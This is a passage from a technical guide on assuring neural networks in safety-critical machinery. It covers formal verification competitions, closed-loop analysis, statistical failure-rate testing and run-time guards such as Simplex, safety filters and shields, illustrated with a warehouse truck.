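The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems. Some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change, so most units stayed either active or inactive for every allowed input. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The researchers who submitted the transformer problems had also removed the easy ones.

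The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result needs confirmation because the submitters had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a verifier that always returned "proved" could also have scored 100%. ACT also gave ten incorrect results in other problem sets.

The traffic-sign results show that high test accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but for 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a small change to the pixels that altered the network's answer. No verifier proved robustness for any of the other nine.

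### A network and its equipment over time

A proof about a controller's commands does not show that the equipment is safe. The truck's speed network might always command zero when a person is within 1.5 m, but a heavily loaded truck could still be moving too fast to stop. To cover this, the verifier also needs a model of the plant, meaning equations that describe how the physical equipment responds to commands. It then analyses the closed loop, in which each command changes the state that the controller measures next:

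1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give in any of those states.
3. Use the equations to bound every state that the equipment could reach before the next command.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The bounds in steps 2 and 3 are usually a little too wide, and the excess carries over into the next round. Suppose the truck starts up to 10 cm to either side of the middle of the aisle, and its controller halves the offset at each step. The truck is within 5 cm of the middle after one step and within 0.1 mm after ten. A verifier that tracks only ranges records an offset between −10 and 10 cm and a correction between −5 and 5 cm. It doesn't record that the correction always opposes the offset, so it adds the ranges and gets −15 to 15 cm. After ten steps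 its bound is nearly 6 m to either side.

Better verifiers keep the correction as a formula that depends on the offset, which solves this example exactly. Real networks and vehicles are nonlinear, so the formulas need error terms, which can grow in the same way. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps but takes more computation.

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verifiers, has a category for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. In the 2026 edition, four verifiers attempted 12 tasks, with networks of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

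All four verifiers proved that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. Each took less than four seconds. The proofs apply only when the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 m/s and the car ahead brakes in one specified way. A safety case for real traffic would need proofs for many more starting speeds and manoeuvres.

Three harder tasks show how far the methods reach:

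- **Quadrotor:** The controller has to bring a small drone to a set height and keep it there. One verifier, CORA, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after reducing each starting range to a hundredth of its width.
- **Pole on a cart:** The controller gives a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 commands in the 10 seconds of the task. Only CORA produced a proof, and it had to cut each of the four starting ranges to 40%. That leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set of states.
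- **Spacecraft docking:** No verifier proved this task for the full starting set, although the simulations looked safe. CORA's set of possible states grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition. It limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the other craft, and both quantities are square roots of sums of squares of the state variables.

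Closed-loop analysis can also find dangers that checks on single outputs may miss. In another task, nine networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The analysis covered four starting vertical speeds. Two of them led to a near collision if the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, and three did if the pilot always chose the worst one, so safety depends on the pilot's response as well as the networks' advice.

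A proof can also depend on the timing of commands. Three verifiers proved that a controller swings a pendulum into a target range in time if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates, under which the same controller misses the target. If the truck's computer sometimes sends a command late, a proof that assumes regular commands no longer applies.

Developers can train a neural network to be easier to verify. For a robot that had to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of possible states instead of single states.

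Progress on these tasks has slowed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026, essentially the same tasks were proved, disproved or left undecided as in 2025, and the main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster.

Another approach is to look for a Lyapunov function, a function of the system's state that decreases at every step until the system settles. A verifier only has to prove that the function decreases over one step from every state in a region the system cannot leave, so errors do not accumulate as they can when it follows the system through time. VNN-COMP included 80 such problems for a simulated drone, and two verifiers solved all of them. Finding a suitable function is difficult, and the proof still depends on the model of the drone.

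### Properties of images

The speed network's inputs are physical quantities, so its developers can write down the region X. For the camera network, they would like to prove that the score exceeds the braking threshold for every image that contains a person in the path. But nobody has a formula for that set of images, and if somebody did, the truck could use it instead of the network.

Researchers usually prove robustness to small pixel changes instead. They take one photograph of a person that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same if every brightness value changes by at most ε. For a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, letting each value change by just one level allows 3⁸¹¹² different images, a number with nearly 4,000 digits, but they all show the same person in the same posture and light. If the person moves a few centimetres, the pixels along their outline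 change by far more than ε, and the proof does not cover the new image.

Robustness is also different from correctness. A network that reports a person in every image, or in none, is perfectly robust because its output never changes.

Robust training can reduce accuracy. One network in VNN-COMP sorts small photographs into ten classes, and its developers trained it to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its answers were both correct and robust for 66.0%. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. The truck's developers could not accept such a loss of accuracy for protection against changes that may never occur in a warehouse.

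Some problem sets use changes with a physical meaning. In one, the camera moves or turns, and the best verifiers solved 99 of 100 problems. The movements were tiny, however, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a truck's camera shakes much more than that when the truck drives over a joint in the floor.

A more ambitious method uses a second network to generate the images. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a generator to produce an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings. They connected it to the steering network so that the verifier could treat the pair as one network with four inputs. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems in this set. The proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so they do not cover a wet taxiway or a faded line if it never produces one. The developers have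 to argue separately that the generated images represent the real ones well enough.

### The proved network and the deployed network

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The difference matters most when a property holds with no margin. In the two-input example, y is exactly 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If engineers convert the network to a more compact number format for the truck's computer, and the weight of x₁ in h₂ changes from 1 to 1.01, then y at that input becomes 1 − 1.01 = −0.01 and the property is false. The team should verify the converted network and, if possible, prove the property with a margin larger than any remaining rounding error.

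The organisers of VNN-COMP have the same problem when they judge counterexamples. They run each one in a fixed software environment, accept it fully only if it violates the property exactly, and record it separately if it comes within 0.0001 of doing so. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that numerical details can still change the verdict on a counterexample very close to the limit. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues said their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee correct results. Some verifiers account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor.

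Verifiers can also have bugs. VNN-COMP tests for them using networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, and problems that contain hidden counterexamples. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. A false counterexample mostly wastes time, because anyone can run the network on it and see that the output is acceptable, but a false proof is dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to recheck it.

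The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its two developers had an AI coding tool write it over about two months. This is encouraging, but a safety assessor would still want to know how the developers checked the program. Running a second verifier gives some protection, provided the two don't share the faulty code, but several verifiers use the same library for linear bounds. Having the verifier write out its proof in steps that a small, separate program can check gives stronger protection. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

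### Proofs in certification

The clearest example of proofs being prepared for certification is in aviation. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace and EASA published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in 2023. Collins also contributed networks to VNN-COMP that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part, such as a bearing or pump, from sensor readings. The properties to be proved are ones an engineer might require, such as that the estimate stays stable if a few readings change by 5% to 40%, and that it moves in the right direction as a reading rises. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

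Collins presents these networks as a realistic case for future avionics, so the results are practice for certification and do not amount to approval. They also concern maintenance planning more than immediate control of an aircraft. Ladner and colleagues say such proofs are intended to help show that a network has no unintended functions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration are developing different policies and verification methods, so a manufacturer that wants to sell in both Europe and the United States may find that evidence prepared for one regulator does not satisfy the other.

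The warehouse truck's developers could realistically prove properties of a small speed network together with a model of the brakes or, more easily, of a simple guard that limits the network's commands. They would have to rely mainly on tests to show that the camera network detects people.

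## Estimating a failure rate from tests

The warehouse truck's camera network is allowed to miss a person in all three frames in at most one in a thousand encounters. The number of encounters its developers must test to show that it meets this limit depends mainly on the limit itself.

### The rule for a test without failures

Let p be the probability that the network misses the person in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want a test so long that a network with a miss rate of p would pass it at most 5% of the time:

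(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995. If the network has no misses in 2,995 encounters, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below one in a thousand. The 95% means that a network with a miss rate of exactly one in a thousand would have about a 95% chance of failing the test by missing at least one encounter. The probability that the tested network is good enough is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the developers knew beforehand.

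| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss, 95% confidence | Encounters without a miss, 99% confidence | Time for one truck at one encounter an hour (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 125 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 340 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multiples, 3/p and 4.6/p, for the target rates in IEC 61508. They wrote the paper because they found the standard's annex on the method sparse and sometimes misleading.

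The team can save time by staging encounters. At one every two minutes, 2,995 encounters take about 100 hours, but three million would take 11 years of continuous testing. The encounters also have to be independent and resemble those in the warehouse. If ten volunteers in the same clothes each walk past the truck 300 times, the result is closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000.

A test that allows no misses will also reject some good networks. A network that misses one person in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of missing somebody during the 2,995 encounters.

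### What one miss does

If the team allows up to k misses, it has to add up the probabilities of 0 to k misses:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

If one miss is allowed, the team needs about 4,740 encounters instead of 2,995 to show that the miss rate is below one in a thousand. If the team stops at 2,995 with one miss, it can claim only that the miss rate is below about one in 630.

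The team has to choose k, the number of misses it will allow, before the test. Suppose it plans to allow none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 encounters. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with no misses in the original test or with one in the extended test, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

Retraining the network to correct the miss changes its weights, so the test count starts again from zero.

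### Why tests cannot show very low rates

In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a system's failure rate is low enough for aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

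Butler and Finelli also examined whether programmers could predict a low failure rate from the progress of debugging. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a long run without failure says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

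t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another million hours is about 0.1%.

They then considered whether a good development process could fill the gap. If a company has succeeded in all of n similar projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will succeed. Ten successes in a row give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

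*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free rule to self-driving cars. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 mph, day and night. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test the injury rate. A company can collect mileage much faster with a large fleet in service, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

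### Using earlier evidence

These totals are so large partly because the calculations leave out what engineers know before the test. Bayesian inference can include it. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. A complete prior is hard to justify, since an optimistic guess about very low rates can determine the result.

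Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. For the truck, the assessor might say only that there is a 90% chance that the network misses at most one person in 10,000. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. Let a be the assessor's initial confidence, ε the miss rate it refers to, and b the limit that the team wants to show. After n encounters without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most b is at least

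a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With a = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, the team needs 830 encounters to reach 95% confidence, instead of 2,995. With a = 0.5 it needs 3,270, so weak earlier evidence makes the test longer. An assessor who started at 95% confidence would need no test, so the length of the test depends heavily on the justification for a.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's example. With the prior evidence they assumed, 69 million miles without a death were enough, instead of 275 million. But in a scenario with 43 deaths, the method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods they compared.

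A single failure can have an even larger effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a hypothetical monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor was initially 90% confident that the monitor made at most about one error in 10¹⁰ decisions. In one case, about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions gave the assessor 95% confidence in a slightly weaker limit. After the monitor then made one error, it took about 10¹³ more correct decisions to restore that confidence.

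That figure applies if the assessor knows whether the error was a needless intervention or a missed danger, and can set a minimum probability for each. If the log records only that an error occurred, the calculation requires about a thousand times fewer correct decisions. Less information therefore makes the monitor look better, even though the assessor is trying to be cautious.

If the assessor knows which type of error occurred but cannot set a minimum rate for each type, no number of correct decisions restores the confidence lost after an error. The least favourable prior then includes the possibility that a good monitor never makes that type of error, so one such error counts as proof that the monitor is bad. Although extreme, this result gives the truck's developers a practical reason to log missed people and false stops separately.

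### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling saves tests by including dangerous cases more often than they occur in service and correcting for this afterwards. Each miss counts with a weight:

weight = share of the case in service / share of the case in the test.

The network from the earlier example misses one kneeling person in 50 and one standing person in 10,000, and 1% of people are kneeling. In 10,000 ordinary encounters, the team would expect only two misses of kneeling people, too few for a good estimate. If half of the encounters involve kneeling people, the team would expect 100 such misses, each weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted total is still two, but its standard error falls from about 70% to 10%.

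The estimate for standing people becomes less precise, because the test now includes only half as many of them. Each miss of a standing person has a weight of 1.98, so one miss can change the total considerably. The method therefore works best when the team already knows which cases are dangerous. If the network's weakness is people carrying ladders and nobody has thought to test for that, extra encounters with kneeling people won't reveal it.

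TR 5469 mentions importance sampling as a way to choose test scenarios. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used it to test complete self-driving systems, and that such approaches typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model.

### Simulation and its fidelity

Simulation seems well suited to the truck. Butler and Finelli found one exception to their argument, a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even their aircraft target would take only 1.3 years. The truck meets only one person an hour. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds to compute, 100 computers can run three million encounters in three and a half days.

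The result applies to the real truck only as far as the simulator is accurate. The team can measure this by staging real encounters and reproducing each one in the simulator. The following inequality always holds:

P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + P(real miss where the simulated network detects the person).

Suppose the team compares 2,995 pairs and finds no real miss that the simulator failed to reproduce. By the failure-free rule, the last term is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The team cannot use this comparison to claim a miss rate below one in a thousand, even after a billion simulated encounters without a miss. To support a claim of one in a million this way, it would need three million real encounters, which simulation was meant to avoid.

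Developers who want to claim more need independent reasons to trust the simulator, such as a tested physical model of the camera and the lighting. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, they should validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings, separately or together, and justify how much difference they tolerate between simulation and reality, though the document sets no numerical limit. A simulator too inaccurate to estimate a miss rate can still be useful for finding faults, since the team can recreate any suspicious case in a physical test.

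### Weighting by the usage profile

A usage profile lists how often each situation occurs in service. If the team estimates a miss rate for each situation, it can multiply each rate by the situation's share and add the results to get an overall miss rate.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimated a failure rate for the YOLOv12 detector from tests on road images labelled by weather and time of day. They counted each labelled person as one trial.

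| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure doesn't show that the result in fog was poor and came from only 22 people. When Herd and colleagues weighted the result for each situation by its share, the estimate was still 65.3%, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large. That corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, so the margin of error is only about 4.6 times as wide. Even this margin may be too narrow, because people in the same image share the same light and weather and so are not independent trials.

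The labels also have to be correct. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-weather results into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose. There were so few real fog cases that a few wrong labels were enough to change it.

### Whether a deterministic model has a failure rate

All these methods treat the network's misses as random events, although the misses are systematic failures. Butler and Finelli opposed reliability figures for critical software, but they accepted that its errors occur at random. They reasoned that although software is simply correct or incorrect, its surroundings supply inputs at random. Pai made the same argument in the aircraft braking case.

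The failure rate is therefore defined for a network under a particular usage profile. Critics can accept this definition and still doubt that anyone knows the profile well enough to apply the definition.

Ladkin and Littlewood believe developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability of safety software, but they set strict conditions. The distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the distribution in the test. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If one rare combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that combination never occurred in the earlier records, the program can fail repeatedly in a new application that otherwise looks the same.

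They also require the testers to notice every failure. This is easy in a staged encounter but hard in service, where nobody may notice that the truck failed to detect a worker who stepped aside. False stops are also hard to identify because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary.

The assumption that successive decisions are independent is another weak point. Salako and Muhammad also calculated that if the assessor has some doubt about this assumption, confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without errors may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

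IEC 61508 reflects both sides of the dispute. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that part 3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while part 7 acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

The truck's developers can reasonably estimate a failure rate of one in a thousand, because it depends mostly on common situations that they can observe and count. A rate of one in a million could depend on a situation that arises once in 100,000 encounters, and nobody is likely to know how often that situation occurs.

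### What TR 5469 accepts

TR 5469 allows for statistical evidence. Clause 8.4.1 notes that a deterministic model's output can seem probabilistic in a complex environment. Engineers already use statistical assumptions for random hardware failures and for proven-in-use software, and the clause describes extending these assumptions to AI as relatively novel but relevant.

Clause 9.4.3 applies this to the detection of people. Developers should test such a function on a large database whose size and coverage they derive from the target failure rate and the confidence interval. Under clause 9.5, developers who cannot prove that a core function is correct can derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system, provided they justify it. If they demonstrate the rate by testing, they should record the method and results.

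None of these clauses specifies a confidence level, a minimum number of tests, or how to count trials that are not independent, so the developers have to agree on these points with the assessor.

### When the profile or the model changes

Gaps in the test evidence can matter more when the usage profile changes. Suppose the team stages 59 encounters with kneeling people and the network detects them all. The team can then be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than 5% of kneeling people. If 1% of the people in the truck's path are kneeling, these misses add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall miss rate. During a stock count in which 20% are kneeling, they could add up to 1 percentage point, ten times the overall miss rate allowed for the truck.

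If the team has a separate failure rate estimate for each situation, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of situations changes and see where it needs more tests. This doesn't help if the situations themselves change.

Updates to the model are harder to deal with. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the environment. They cite methods for carrying over evidence from an earlier version, but some of these assume that the new version is an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a neural network, since retraining can improve its performance in some cases and worsen it in others. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noted that a bad correction to a conventional program can reduce its reliability by any amount.

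The truck's developers could repeat 100 hours of staged encounters for every release. They should vary the people, clothing and positions each time to avoid leakage.

### What test bodies offer

Certification companies have begun to offer statistical testing of AI as a service. In 2026, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, which makes software for testing AI. The companies say QuantPi's platform provides statistical guarantees and confidence limits for a system's behaviour without access to the model's parameters or training data. Manufacturers can use the results as evidence when a certification body assesses their product. The partnership focuses initially on robots, autonomous machines and regulated industrial applications.

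QuantPi's chief executive says that a notified body responsible for the Machinery Regulation has formally recognised the company's evidence. This could matter to the truck's manufacturer, who may need a notified body's assessment to sell the truck in the EU. However, the announcement does not include test results, the failure rates the platform has demonstrated or the number of trials it used. The 3/p rule also applies to black-box tests of the model. A manufacturer considering the service should ask how many independent trials support each confidence limit, and whose usage profile they represent.

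## Limiting unsafe commands with back-up controllers and safety filters

The truck's developers could test whether the camera network misses fewer than one person in a thousand, but not whether it misses fewer than one in a million. They would have less to prove about the network if they added a guard, a simpler component that checks commands during operation and overrides unsafe ones.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence in a component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a trained network. Engineers can understand a guard that thoroughly if it is written as conventional software. The safety case then depends on the guard, and the network only has to be good enough that the guard seldom intervenes. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 similarly describes an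 architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving the AI alone.

This works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary.

A self-driving car is harder to guard, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion, but it needs to know where the pedestrians are. If it gets their positions from the same network that plans the manoeuvre, the check will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Developers must therefore choose between guards without AI, whose interventions may be crude, and guards with learned perception, which can act earlier and more smoothly but nobody can yet fully assure. Sometimes they can avoid the choice by changing the task,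 for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it does not need sophisticated perception.

### A speed limit for the warehouse truck

The truck's guard could measure distances with the laser scanner instead of the camera network. Suppose the scanner, computer and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the truck then brakes at 1 m/s². A speed v is allowed if the truck can stop within the free distance d:

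0.5v + v²/2 ≤ d.

Three metres allow 2 m/s, because 1 + 2 = 3. One metre allows 1 m/s, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The rule's reliability depends on the accuracy of the distance reading. In the first three rows of the table, the truck travels at 2 m/s towards a stationary person, and the guard starts an emergency stop when the reading falls to 3 m.

| True distance | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 m | The truck stops just in time |
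| 2 m | 3 m | The truck hits the person at 1.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 3 m | The truck hits the person at 2 m/s, before the brakes act |
| 3 m | 1 m | The guard limits the truck to 1 m/s, although 2 m/s would be safe |

If the developers know that readings are never wrong by more than half a metre, they can subtract half a metre from each one. The speed limit at a reading of 3 m is then 1.8 m/s, only slightly lower than without the margin. A margin does not help if the sensor fails to detect the person. Like the five speed rules, this rule is safe only for people who stand still.

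### Switching to a back-up controller

In the Simplex architecture, a run-time monitor decides whether a high-performance controller or a back-up controller is in charge. The back-up controller is simpler, and engineers assure it separately. Engineers use the broader term "run-time assurance" for designs of this kind. Simplex works as follows:

1. During design, engineers calculate the recovery region, which contains the states from which the back-up controller can still bring the equipment to safety.
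2. In operation, the learned controller is in charge as long as the equipment stays in this region.
3. At each check, the monitor predicts the state at the next check. If that state is outside the region, the monitor switches to the back-up controller immediately.
4. The back-up controller brings the equipment well inside the region before the learned controller takes over again.

For the truck, the back-up controller could apply the brakes, and the recovery region would be every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the inequality.

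The prediction in step 3 prevents late switching. Suppose the monitor checks the truck every 0.1 seconds. When the truck is moving at 2 m/s and is 3.1 m from a person, it is still inside the region, but by the next check it is 2.9 m away and needs 3 m to stop. If the monitor switches only then, the truck hits the person at about 0.4 m/s.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a real pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. They approximated the recovery region by the inequality xᵀPx < 1, where x contains the angles and speeds and P is a matrix chosen to make the region as large as possible. The monitor switches to the back-up controller when xᵀPx reaches 1, and returns to the neural network only when it falls below 0.1. This gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When the researchers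 pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the back-up controller, which restored the pendulum's balance.

They left out the prediction in step 3 because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. This caused no failures in their experiments, but they advise designers to account for it. The monitor also switches to the back-up controller if the network's command is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so a slightly larger network might have triggered the back-up controller just by being late.

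A small recovery region makes Simplex restrictive because the monitor has to intervene in many states that are actually safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing between several back-up controllers according to the situation, which gives the learned controller more room to operate. Another variant, Neural Simplex, passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switching, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

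### Correcting commands with a safety filter

A safety filter changes a command only as much as is needed to keep the system within safe limits. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In every safe state, at least one available command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The function may decrease, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h does. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, provided that the model of its motion is accurate. In each control cycle, the filter finds the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies the inequality.

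For the truck, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − 0.5v − v²/2.

If the person stands still, d shrinks at the rate v. With acceleration a, the inequality becomes

a ≤ (γh − v) / (0.5 + v).

The table shows the limit at 2 m/s with γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m | 0.4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 4 m | 1 m | −0.4 m/s² |
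| 3 m | 0 | −0.8 m/s² |

The filter starts to slow the truck gently at 5 m, whereas Simplex would allow 2 m/s until about 3 m and then brake hard. With γ = 4, the filter would start slowing it at 3.5 m. The truck can always brake hard enough, because the inequality never requires more than v/(0.5 + v), which is less than 1 m/s².

Finding a suitable h is difficult for more complicated machines. A predictive filter avoids this by simulating a path to a safe stop. It calculates where the learned controller's command would put the truck one cycle later and checks whether braking from there would stop it in time. If so, the filter passes the command on and stores the braking plan. If not, it looks for a similar command that passes the check, or else carries out the plan stored in the previous cycle. The truck therefore always has a plan for stopping safely, as long as nothing unexpected enters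 its path.

Jäger and colleagues mention that safety filters can chatter, with corrections alternating rapidly. TR 5469 points out that barrier functions do not actively bring a system back towards safer states. It therefore describes using them to decide when to switch to a conventional controller, an approach that combines the filter's mathematics with the Simplex structure.

Some filters account for uncertain perception. *GUARDIAN* (2026) calculates a set of states the system could be in, given a bounded disturbance of the perception model's input, and chooses a command based on the whole set. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, deliberately altered observations made the unfiltered aircraft violate its safety limits. With the filter, an aircraft starting from the same position stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1-second control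 cycle.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A program that learns by trial and reward has to try actions before it knows their consequences. A shield blocks the actions that could break a formal rule, such as "the truck never enters an occupied part of the aisle". Engineers usually construct one in three steps:

1. They describe the system as a finite set of states and actions, with a model of how each action changes the state.
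2. They remove every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which no action reliably avoids the removed ones, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. In each remaining state, they permit only the actions that keep the system within this set.

During training, the program proposes an action, and the shield either allows it or substitutes a permitted one. The shield can remain in place after training.

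This construction assumes that the shield has access to the true state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) drop this assumption in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They use labelled test data to estimate how often the perception network gives each output in each true state, with a confidence interval for each estimate. The shield permits an action only if the probability that it is safe is at least a threshold β, even under the least favourable values in those intervals.

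Their worked example can be applied to the truck. Suppose the probability that the aisle is clear is between 40% and 60%. The network reports "clear" 70–90% of the time when the aisle is clear, and 20–40% of the time when somebody is there. After one report of "clear", the lowest possible probability that the aisle really is clear is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%.

With β = 0.6, the shield does not let the truck drive on, despite the report.

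The guarantee weakens quickly over time. In Scarbro and Mangal's test cases, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is β to the power H. Over the 20 steps of their aircraft-taxiing case, even β = 0.95 guarantees only about a 36% chance of staying safe (0.95²⁰). They acknowledge that the guarantee can become meaningless even when the system is very safe in simulation. Their strictest method was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344.

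An older type of shield considers only which states are possible, not how likely they are. In the taxiing case, it could not guarantee safety in any situation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, in which the network returns a set of states that contains the true one with a stated probability. Scarbro and Mangal object that this probability may no longer hold if the aircraft visits a different mix of states from the one in the data. A shield can itself change this mix by altering the aircraft's path.

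### The aircraft-taxiing experiments

Several groups have tested guards on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centreline. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The edge of the taxiway is much further from the centreline (8 m in one later study), so a guard has room to correct the network's errors.

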